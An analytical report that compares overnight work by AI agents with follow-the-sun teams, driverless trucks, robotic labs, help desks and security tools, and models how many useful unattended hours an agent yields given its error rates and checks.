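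*Global Software Development* (Ó Conchúir, Ågerfalk and colleagues, 2009) drew on twelve interviews at three American companies with software teams in Ireland and concluded that the gain from time zones was a "mythical benefit". One company handed testing between sites and another did so with defects and support requests, but none used follow-the-sun for development itself. The companies tended to move their teams' hours closer together so that colleagues could talk, and one refused to divide development over more than two time zones. A manager regularly took calls from American colleagues at 6:00 and warned that people would burn out. Twelve interviews are a small sample, but the interviewees had good reason to want the extra hours.

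#### The delay from working across sites

Stronger evidence on the drawbacks of distance comes from ordinary projects that several sites share, with no attempt to work through the night. *An Empirical Study of Global Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2001) combined a survey of developers with a company's records of changes to its code. Work that crossed sites took much longer than work within one site, and needed more people even when the changes were equally large and complex. Ó Conchúir and colleagues cite a related finding by Herbsleb's group that requests for changes took 2.5 times as long when they involved more than one site. The delay was also closely related to how much people felt their distant colleagues helped out when workloads were heavy.

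Even a small time difference is harmful. Espinosa and Carmel cite a study in which a one-hour difference removed four hours of shared working time a day, one at each end of the day and one for each site's lunch break. *Working Around the Clock*, a study of communication within firms, reports that researchers suspect most of the harm comes from losing live conversation, such as calls and meetings. It also notes important gaps in the evidence on how far time differences reduce live conversation.

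The most recent figures come from Looi and Szepan (2026), *Outsourcing in Global Software Development*, which surveyed 80 customers who had hired software companies abroad. Half used suppliers with a time difference of five hours or less (nearshore), and half used suppliers with a larger difference (farshore). The customers rated their projects from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Nearshore | Farshore |
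| --- | --- | --- |
| How often projects succeed | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Quality of the work | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| How often schedule problems arise | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| How often communication is a problem | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Effort needed to manage the project | 3.4 | 3.8 |

All five differences are statistically significant. The gap in schedule problems was wider among customers who used agile methods (2.4 against 3.3), which fits the idea that time-zone differences hurt most when colleagues settle details by talking.

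The survey is limited because its ratings are opinions, Looi and Szepan found many of the customers through social media and professional contacts, and distant suppliers differ from near ones in more than time zone. One interview partly addresses the last limit, because the people and the work stayed the same while the time difference grew. A manager in Paris had worked with the same team in Eastern Europe for over a year when he moved to Seattle. After the move, he found the team less efficient, harder to manage and more prone to misunderstandings.

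Respondents did not have to be practising follow-the-sun, so the survey does not test the method directly. It does show what customers with large time differences think of them. In the six follow-up interviews, round-the-clock work came up only once as a reason for hiring a distant supplier, less often than talent or cost.

### Does the comparison hold for an agent?

An unattended agent avoids some of the problems that defeated these teams. If it starts a job at 15:00 and finishes at 3:00, there is no handoff at 17:00, so it doesn't need an hour to explain its work and another to catch up. It also needs no second payroll, and nobody has to take a call at 6:00. An agent continuing its own work comes close to the shift with no lost hours in the table above, so the follow-the-sun record is too pessimistic a guide on this point.

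This is true only while the same run continues. A scheduled run starts each night from its saved instruction, much as a new team starts from a handoff note. Its context comes from that instruction, the code and any written records, which someone has to keep up to date.

A long run by a single agent has a milder version of the same problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software around it may condense the earlier steps into a summary, which serves as the agent's handoff note to itself. If the summary leaves out why the agent rejected an approach at 19:00, the agent may try it again at 1:00. Written records help here as they do between human teams, and Hess and Audy's practice of writing the tests first would carry over unchanged.

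#### Questions in the night

Getting help is harder for the agent than for a second team. A developer who takes over in India can ask a colleague who may have worked on the same program for years, and can telephone the first team if their hours overlap. An agent working at 1:00 can start a second agent and ask it, but the second has no more access than the first to what only the team knows, such as which customers still depend on an old feature.

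An agent with a question at 19:00 can't get clarification until morning, so it has to risk one of the other three costs that Espinosa and Carmel list. If it waits, it loses 14 hours to delay. If it guesses wrong, the team has to redo the work. Suppose it guesses right four times out of five. Over five such nights, waiting produces nothing, while guessing produces 56 hours of sound work and one night's work that somebody must recognise as wrong and undo. Guessing is worthwhile when mistakes are easy to spot, but not when the wrong guess looks plausible and the code is already in use, because clearing up then takes people's time, which is scarcer than the agent's.

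Unlike a distant team, the agent is available for its reviewers' whole working day. Two sites with no shared hours can spend a week clearing up a misunderstanding, one email at a time. A question left over from the night delays the agent's work by at most one night or weekend, because at 9:00 the team can go back and forth with the agent until the matter is clear.

People who use agents have also copied one of the teams' tactics for coping with time differences, staying reachable at all hours. Espinosa and Carmel list this tactic and warn that it disrupts private life. The programmer 0x4d44 did much the same in the evenings and at weekends. A company with offices in several time zones could instead pass the job of approving from site to site while the agent keeps doing the work.

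#### Taking the work over in the morning

A job that the agent does not finish alone still has to be handed over. McKinsey describes companies that give work to agents every evening. If engineers and agents take turns on the same job, they work like a follow-the-sun team with two sites. The extra work of starting and ending each shift then returns, and the engineers do nearly all of it.

If an engineer spends half an hour each evening briefing an agent and an hour and a half each morning working out what it changed, her own work drops from eight hours a day to six, the same loss as in the model by Czekster and colleagues. To make up for those two hours, the agent must do the equivalent of two hours of her work each night, on average.

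An engineer who spends two hours of her eight-hour day on the overhead of using an overnight agent comes out ahead if the agent averages more than two hours' worth of usable work a night, which is easy to achieve if its nights usually go well. If it produces eight hours' worth on three nights out of five, the pair completes 54 hours' worth in a week, compared with 40 for the engineer alone. If it produces only three hours' worth on every second night, the pair averages 37.5 hours a week, and she would do better to leave it switched off. A second human team with the same overhead would reliably add six hours every night, but would cost far more than the agent. The agent's night is twice as long as that team's shift, but its output varies much more, and the engineer spends her two hours whether or not the night goes well.

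## What have trucks, laboratories and help desks gained by running through the night?

Some trades have added working hours by automating part of the work, which is closer to running an agent alone overnight than the follow-the-sun approach of adding people. Trucking companies have used self-driving systems, chemists have used robots, help desks have used chatbots, and security teams have used software that cuts off intruders.

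Working through the night is worth much more in some of these trades than in others, because some work arrives at night, while other work could be done then but can wait until morning. A chemist whose furnace sits cold until 9 a.m. usually loses only time. At 2 a.m., a customer locked out of an account is already waiting for help, and an intruder in a company's network may already be copying files.

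### Trucks that need no rest

American law lets a trucker drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and requires a 30-minute break after eight hours and 10 hours of rest after reaching the daily limit (Jacobs, *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*). A truck with only one driver stands idle during that rest.

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that makes a self-driving system for heavy trucks, began hauling freight without drivers in Texas in April 2025. In February 2026, Aurora (2026) announced that it had validated driverless operation on the roughly 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and claimed that eliminating rest breaks can cut transit times "nearly in half". Jacobs puts the trip at about 15 hours.

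"Nearly in half" slightly overstates the saving, which is 41%. A lone driver who needs the same 15 hours at the wheel drives for 11, takes the half-hour break and the 10 hours of rest along the way, and then drives the last four. The trip takes 25.5 hours, so the driverless truck saves 10.5 hours.

How much of that saving the customer gets depends on when the load leaves and when somebody can unload it. Suppose it is a weekday in summer, when Phoenix is two hours behind Texas, and the Phoenix warehouse unloads trucks from 8:00 to 17:00. Arrival times below are in Phoenix time.

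| Load leaves Fort Worth | Driverless truck arrives | Lone driver arrives | Unloading starts earlier by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:00 | 21:00 the same day | 7:30 the next day | 0 hours |
| 12:00 | 1:00 the next day | 11:30 the next day | 3.5 hours |
| 17:00 | 6:00 the next day | 16:30 the next day | 8.5 hours |
| 20:00 | 9:00 the next day | 19:30 the next day | 23 hours |

The truck that leaves at 8:00 has to wait after it arrives, like the coding agent that finished at 3:30 on a Saturday and waited for its reviewer. The truck that leaves at 20:00 gains more than twice the hours it saved on the road, because the lone driver arrives after the warehouse closes and loses a whole night.

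Even before Aurora, carriers could keep a truck moving despite the rest rule by putting two drivers in the cab, one sleeping while the other drove. A driverless truck arrives no earlier than such a pair, so in that case it saves wages rather than time. Aurora itself compares its trucks with fleets that use one driver per truck.

#### Miles per truck

Carriers care about a truck's whole week as well as the single trip. Aurora reports in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the driverless trucks it runs for the carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week, and gives an annual rate of more than 225,000 miles per truck. That annual rate requires about 4,330 miles every week, with no week off for repairs. Aurora expects its system to let customers more than double their trucks' utilisation.

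At the speed of the Phoenix run, 4,000 miles take about 60 hours. A truck that can run around the clock therefore spends a little over a third of the week at highway speed, less than the 80 hours that the programmer 0x4d44 got from a coding agent in a good week. The other 108 hours presumably go to loading, fuel, slow roads, maintenance and waiting for the next load.

Sand is a better match for a truck that can run all night. Oil and gas producers pump it into wells, and Detmar Logistics, which delivers it in West Texas, says operators are moving to round-the-clock schedules, so part of the demand comes at night. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) forecast that its trucks would haul sand for Detmar for more than 20 hours a day on a 60-mile route, effectively doubling the amount Detmar can move. No trip on that route comes near the 11-hour limit, so the extra hours let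 each truck carry more loads but don't speed up any one of them.

Detmar could in principle get much the same gain by having a second driver take over the truck when the first one's shift ends, if it could find one. Aurora promotes its trucks partly as a way around the difficulty of finding drivers. Its *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) describes the Fort Worth to El Paso route as notoriously hard to staff and difficult for a driver to complete in a day. Aurora (2026) told investors that by July 2026 trucks with nobody behind the wheel were running on the Detmar route. The doubling is still a forecast, made before those runs began.

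#### What the trucks still need people for

These are all company figures, and they cover few miles. Aurora counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles from its launch to the end of June 2026. It says every load arrived on time, and it attributes no collisions to its system. Two trucks running at the rate it claims for the Werner trucks would cover that distance in a year. Serious truck crashes are too rare for 440,000 miles to show how the system compares with human drivers.

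Aurora's driverless trucks lost many of the extra hours to bad weather in their first year. The company says that bad weather of all kinds constrained its driverless running in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. In February 2026 it released software that can drive through rain, fog and heavy wind, and in its May letter it promised a further release for more severe rain.

Driverless trucks also still rely on people along the route. In Aurora's trials, the truck drives itself to the pump and truck-stop staff fill the tank. In the summer of 2026, Aurora was still testing weigh stations under supervision. Many of its earlier trucks carried an observer in the cab because manufacturers such as Paccar required one, and Aurora did not launch a fleet meant to run without observers until July. When a truck breaks down, the driver is supposed to set out warning triangles on the road. American regulators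 granted Aurora a five-year exemption that lets its trucks use warning lights on the cab instead, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors.

Aurora has added trucks more slowly than it planned. In February it expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. By early December just over 20 were built or in the fleet, with 20 a week due to follow, as *Aurora Innovation Aktie* reports. On its October call the company blamed supply delays and component quality checks, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). Its competitor Kodiak had not started driverless long-haul runs as of September. Kodiak said it had finished 93% of its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

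### Laboratories that run for days

The chemist's working day limits how much a chemistry laboratory can do, though chemists have long used part of the night. Many solid materials form when mixed powders bake for hours, so a chemist can load a furnace before going home and empty it in the morning. A robot can instead empty the furnace at 23:00, measure the result and load the next batch.

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a wheeled, one-armed robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water with light. The robot moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, and an algorithm used each batch of results to choose the next mixtures. It completed 688 experiments in eight days, and its best mixture was six times as active as the one it started from. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, about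 3.6 times the maximum of 48 that a chemist could have worked in office hours.

That is close to the maximum of 4.2, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Each experiment was a variation on the last, an instrument could score the result as a single number, and a failed mixture cost almost nothing.

#### The A-Lab's seventeen days

The best-known automated laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The A-Lab tried to make compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Language models trained on published papers proposed a recipe for each compound. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product, and software estimated from an X-ray pattern how much of the target compound had formed.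 If it was less than half, another algorithm chose a new recipe.

The A-Lab ran for 17 days without stopping, tried 355 recipes and, as first published, made 41 of its 58 targets. Only 37% of the recipes worked, but after a failure the lab went straight on to another attempt, even at 3:00 on a Sunday. Its 17 days amount to 408 hours, or just over ten weeks of office hours. The actual time saved over a chemist could be smaller or larger, depending on how many furnace runs the chemist would have left overnight and how many samples one person can handle in a day.

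The dispute was over what the laboratory had made. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through the products one by one and concluded that the run had discovered no new materials. They raised two main problems. The A-Lab identified its powders by automatically fitting calculated X-ray patterns to the measured ones, and these fits were unreliable. The predictions also gave each element its own fixed places in the crystal, but in real materials two similar elements often share the same places at random, and the result is frequently a compound that chemists already know. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this disordered kind.

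Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person with enough time could analyse the samples better, and said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The two positions are partly compatible. The robots ran for 17 days and made powders, many of them close to the intended composition. But if throughput includes only work that expert chemists accept, the count of new materials falls from 41 to near zero. The laboratory produced samples faster than its own checks could tell new materials from known ones, and outside specialists then had to do that by hand.

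#### Newer laboratories

Some of the larger recent gains come from filling idle minutes, whatever the time of day. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), by Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues at North Carolina State University, describes a laboratory that pumps chemicals through thin tubes. Earlier versions waited up to an hour for each reaction to settle before measuring it. The new one keeps changing the mixture and measures continuously, so it collects at least ten times as much data in the same period, more than double the 4.2-fold maximum gain from running round the clock.

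Language models have also begun to design the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned six rounds of tests in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, covering more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, and had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. The result covers only one test protein, and people still handled the reagents and oversaw the procedures. A claim of lower cost is easier to check than a claim of a new crystal, because it requires only measuring the protein produced and adding up the cost of the ingredients.

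### Help desks

A help desk has no control over when requests arrive. For a firm with customers spread evenly around the world, 76% of requests would come outside one office's hours. A company that sells payroll software to local businesses will get far fewer requests outside those hours, since its customers mostly work the same hours it does. A food-delivery firm, however, may do most of its business in the evening.

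A request that arrives at a random moment on a weeknight waits eight hours on average for the office to open, and one that arrives at the weekend waits 32. Half the closed hours fall at the weekend, so the average wait for a closed-hours request is 20 hours. If 30% of requests arrive while the office is closed and staff answer the rest at once, the average wait over all requests is six hours. If a chatbot then settles two thirds of the closed-hours requests immediately, the average falls to two hours, although customers whose problems it can't solve wait as long as before.

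Staffing a help desk outside working hours is expensive. Keeping one person on duty for those 128 hours a week takes 3.2 full-time jobs, before allowing for holidays and sickness, and a small firm might get only five requests a night. A chatbot costs little when nobody is using it, so its advantage over a night shift is greatest where requests are few.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published some of the most quoted results. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Customers finished their business in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. The assistant works at all hours, but the figures combine day and night, so they don't show what the night cover was worth. The earlier average of 11 minutes is also too short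 to include overnight waits, so the improvement must come mostly from faster conversations.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. A customer who disputes a charge or fears fraud may need someone with the authority to decide the case. If that person works only during the day, the case waits until morning whatever the chatbot does.

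Suppliers' resolution rates for night-time requests also need careful interpretation. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A dissatisfied customer who might ask for a person at 14:00 may give up and go to bed at 2:00. If he telephones the next day, the help desk has two records of one problem, and the first may count as resolved.

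### Security teams

Security teams have the strongest case for night cover, because attackers can choose when to strike. *They Come in the Night* (2020), from the security company FireEye, examined ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. In 76% of them, the criminals started encrypting at a weekend, or on a weekday before 8:00 or after 18:00.

That share overstates how deliberately attackers choose those hours, which make up 118 of the week's 168. Attackers who struck at random times would launch 70% of their attacks then. Sophos, another security company, reported a higher figure of 83% for its 2024 cases in *It Takes Two* (2025). If its business hours are about as long as FireEye's, attacks were roughly twice as frequent per hour when the office was closed. So attackers seem to prefer nights and weekends, but the 83% is mostly due to offices being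 open for so few hours.

The launch is also the last step of an attack. FireEye found that in three quarters of its cases the encryption began at least three days after the first sign of the intruder. An ordinary weekend closure lasts only 64 hours, so three days nearly always include a full working day in which a daytime team could have noticed the intruder. For those attacks, better daytime monitoring might have prevented as much damage as a night shift would.

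Fast attacks leave no such opportunity. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first computer they controlled to another one, down from 48 minutes the year before. Sophos found that attackers typically took 11 hours to make their first attempt on Active Directory, the system that controls who may log in to what on many company networks. At that pace, an intruder who got in at 18:00 would make that attempt at 5:00, four hours before a 9:00 start to the working day.

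Sophos also compared customers whose networks its staff monitor around the clock with organisations that called for help after an attack. In attacks without ransomware, the intruder had typically been inside for one day in the monitored networks and 11.5 days in the others. The difference was much smaller for ransomware, three days compared with four. Sophos sells the monitoring service, and the organisations that call after an attack are ones whose own defences missed it, so the comparison overstates the benefit of monitoring. It also can't separate the effect of the extra hours from the effect of having specialists at all.

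Software can act within those 29 minutes while the analyst is asleep. It can disconnect a laptop from the network or suspend an account at 2:00. If the alarm was false, an analyst can undo the action at 9:00, and one employee has lost an evening. Security teams are more careful about machines that many people depend on. Disconnecting a hospital's patient-records server on a false alarm could do more harm than the attack, so a company may want a person to approve that step and pay somebody to be on call for it. After the software has stopped the attack, people still need days or weeks to trace how the intruder got in, rebuild the affected machines and tell customers what was stolen.

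## How much of a night can an agent use without help?

A coding agent that works from 17:00 to 9:00 makes a long series of decisions, unlike software that disconnects a hacked laptop at 2:00, which makes one decision that an analyst can undo in the morning. Most of the agent's decisions depend on earlier ones, and nobody is there to catch a bad one. How much of the night is useful therefore depends on how long the agent runs before it makes a serious mistake or gets stuck. The closest measurements come from tests of the longest tasks agents can complete and from companies' records of their own agents.

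### What a time horizon measures

The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, so it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long.

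METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance falls to 50% or 80%.

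This procedure doesn't measure how long an agent can run by itself. METR warns readers not to interpret the horizon that way, but some still do. Anthropic writes that METR found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model "could work for" at least 16 hours. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code records, uses METR's trend to predict that agents will run for four hours on one task by the end of 2026.

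METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic describes an incident in which training jobs began crashing by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude the problem with few instructions, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The work would normally take two to three days, so Claude was eight to twelve times faster than a person, counting eight hours to a day.

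An agent working at eight times human speed takes two hours to finish a task that takes a person 16. If a team assigned it only that task at 17:00, it would be idle from 19:00. A single task that kept it busy until 9:00 would take a person 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. A four-hour test run still takes four hours when an agent starts it, so a job that consists mostly of waiting can fill a night even if the agent has little to do.

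An agent with a short horizon can also run all night if it has a list of separate short tasks. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them up. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour could work on such a list from Friday to Monday and get about half of the problems right.

### How firm the figures are

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 80% figure is more useful to a team deciding whether to leave an agent alone, since few teams would accept a 50% chance of failure.

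When METR published the result, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially in some areas but were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

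Even within METR's range, the horizon depends on how analysts treat the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a corrected mistake that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times, which often rest on a few people's attempts. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and Mythos Preview's four hours could be anything from under two hours to just over nine.

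Estimates of how fast horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of how long they are now. METR's earlier chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, and ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that rate, four hours in the spring would become 16 hours eight months later.

#### Tests and real work

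Naam argues that the horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. From figures the companies have released, he estimates that agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's chart to the newest models would predict tasks of roughly six hours at Google (41 times as long) and nine hours at OpenAI (33 times as long). He finds that the length of real tasks agents could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

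Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times professionals who come to each task with little background, like a new hire, and Naam says a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Dividing nine hours by ten leaves 54 minutes, still more than three times what he estimates for OpenAI. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people scored the work as a whole.

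Newer models also fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### How often people stepped in at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports from the company's own records that more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. As in METR's tests, task length is the time a person would need.

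OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its definition of a researcher includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A task with one short correction counts the same as a task with ten, so the measure shows how common help was but not how much help the agents needed.

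Tunguz, the investor who compared OpenAI's agents with extra factory shifts, describes engineers untangling "a 50% scrap rate" from robots that ran all night. He appears to have mistaken the intervention figure for a failure rate. The figure covers only tasks that succeeded, and OpenAI did not say that the interventions happened at night.

Suppose a team gives its agents 100 jobs of this length, and 60 succeed, 32 of them after someone stepped in. As at OpenAI, more than half of the successes had help, but 40% of the jobs failed. If nobody had been available, the 28 jobs done without help would still have succeeded. Some of the other 32 would have failed, some would have stopped to wait, and some might have turned out well enough without the correction. The unattended total would therefore be between 28 and 60.

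OpenAI's next report gives a more direct figure. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 13% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The share for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

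| Kind of work at OpenAI | Share agents completed unaided |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) takes its title from this unevenness. An agent that watches a training run overnight is much more likely to manage alone than one that writes the code to serve a model to customers.

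Anthropic reports higher success, though on a different measure. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic sorted sessions by how open-ended the task was, while OpenAI sorted by length, and another copy of Claude judged success. Anthropic's staff still work alongside their agents. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed the company's internal data until late October, and staff told it that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

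### How long agents run in practice

Most runs end within minutes. Jellyfish, whose software tracks the output of engineering teams, examined its customers' Claude Code sessions in spring 2026. The median session lasted one minute. Only 5% lasted longer than eight minutes, 1% longer than 27 minutes and 0.1% longer than 94 minutes, which is about a tenth of a 16-hour night.

People ask coding agents many small things, such as why a test fails or what a function does, and the session ends when the agent has answered. These short times therefore reflect what users ask for, and are weak evidence of how long an agent could have kept working.

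The longest sessions also include a lot of waiting, because Jellyfish counts idle time as running time. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Running times for the longest 0.1% also changed with the model. They stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes under Claude Opus 4.6, rose above 150 when users first tried Opus 4.7, and settled near 90 by late April.

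The longest agent turns in Jellyfish Research's data led to fewer merged pull requests per hour than the shortest, although Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive. A turn is the stretch between one human input and the next. The longest 0.1% of turns led to 11 times as many merged pull requests per turn as the shortest 90%, but they lasted more than 11 times as long, at least 94 minutes compared with less than eight. Waiting for tests explains some of the lower hourly rate, and the jobs may also have been harder.

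People already leave their longest runs mostly alone, at least for an hour or two. A person was active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns and in 9% of the short ones. Long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 for closely supervised ones. Jellyfish can't say whether the difference reflects easier progress or agents that went off track with nobody to stop them.

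### Useful hours before a mistake

There is no published figure for the average time before an unattended agent goes wrong, so the calculations below use an invented average of eight hours. They assume that the risk is the same in every hour, however long the agent has been working, and that only the work done before the mistake is useful.

The chance that the run is still sound after t hours is then e^(−t/8), where e is about 2.718. That is 88% after one hour, 37% after eight and 14% after 16. Adding up these chances over a run of T hours gives the expected useful time:

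8 × (1 − e^(−T/8)).

A 16-hour night yields 6.9 useful hours. A 64-hour weekend yields only 8.0, because 86% of runs have already gone wrong by 9:00 on Saturday. Useful time falls from an average of 56 minutes in the first hour of the night to about nine minutes in the sixteenth.

The result is much better if the agent spends the night on sixteen independent one-hour tasks. Each has an 88% chance of success, so about 14 succeed. A mistake at 19:00 ruins only one task, because the agent starts the next one afresh.

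| Average running time before a mistake | Useful hours from one long job, 16-hour night | Useful hours from one long job, 64-hour weekend | Good results from sixteen one-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| 8 hours | 6.9 | 8.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 hours | 12.6 | 27.7 | 15.5 |

Eight hours is generous for hard jobs. An agent that works four times as fast as a person takes an hour and a half to do a job that takes a person six hours. If it has a 35% chance of finishing that job unaided, as at OpenAI in October, it makes about one serious mistake every hour and a half of running. At that rate, an agent on a long job would get less out of the whole night than the top row of the table shows.

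The formula also assumes that half-finished jobs are worth something, though many are not. The agent that replaced an outdated library on a Friday took eleven hours to finish the job after its plan was approved. If it made a mistake every eight hours on average, it would finish without one about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, a reviewer might be able to save the early work, but she would first have to find where it went wrong.

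### Checks and restarts

An agent that notices its own mistakes loses much less time. Suppose it tests its work at the end of every hour and returns to the last version that passed whenever a test fails. A mistake that the test catches then wastes one hour, but a mistake that it misses spoils all the work that follows. The figures below use the same eight-hour average and exclude testing time.

| Share of mistakes the test catches | Useful hours, 16-hour night | Useful hours, 64-hour weekend |
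| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Half | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Four fifths | 11.9 | 29.4 |
| All | 14.1 | 56.5 |

The top row is a little below the earlier 6.9 and 8.0 because an hour with a mistake now counts as zero. With a perfect test, one long job yields as much as sixteen separate tasks. The library job would take about twelve and a half hours instead of eleven because the agent would have to repeat some hours, so it would end around 5:00 on Saturday instead of 3:30. Nobody looks at it before Monday, so the only downside for the team is the extra computing.

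A better test helps most over a weekend. If the test catches four fifths of mistakes instead of half, the agent gains 2.6 useful hours in a night, but its useful hours over a weekend double.

How much a test can catch depends on the work. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. After every change, the agent can time the code and run the checks to see whether the change helped. An agent choosing which experiment to run next has no such test, and may only learn that it chose badly when a person reads the results. TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort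 to correct.

#### Trying again

Agents work faster than people, so they can often attempt the same job several times in a night. If a job takes two hours and succeeds 35% of the time, an agent can try it eight times before morning. If the attempts were independent and a test could reliably pick out a good one, the agent would have a 97% chance of ending up with a successful result.

Repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR found that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, one attempt at each task completes half of them, a second attempt raises that to 58%, and more attempts can't raise it past 67%.

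Restarting a failed agent helps only if the agent could do the job and failed by bad luck. If it fails eight times overnight, the team has paid for eight runs, but by morning it has at least learned that the job needs a person or a different plan.

### When the risk is uneven

The risk of outside failures, such as a test service going down or a connection dropping, is roughly constant through the night, however well the agent is working. Mistakes in the work itself follow a different pattern.

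OpenAI's October figures can be used to test whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a job. If it does, doubling a job's length should square the chance of success. Agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so we would expect them to finish about 21% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. They finished 35%. Researchers may have picked their long jobs more carefully, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that much of the risk comes with the job itself and grows slowly with its length.

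METR's data show a similar pattern for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the models hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily again for longer tasks.

One likely source of early risk is a misread instruction. Suppose an agent misunderstands what the team wants in the first few minutes of half its runs, and makes no mistakes in the other half. It then averages eight useful hours in a 16-hour night, close to the 6.9 under constant risk. Over a 64-hour weekend it averages 32, four times as many as under constant risk. The choice between the two models therefore hardly affects the value of a weeknight run, but it determines whether a weekend run is worth starting.

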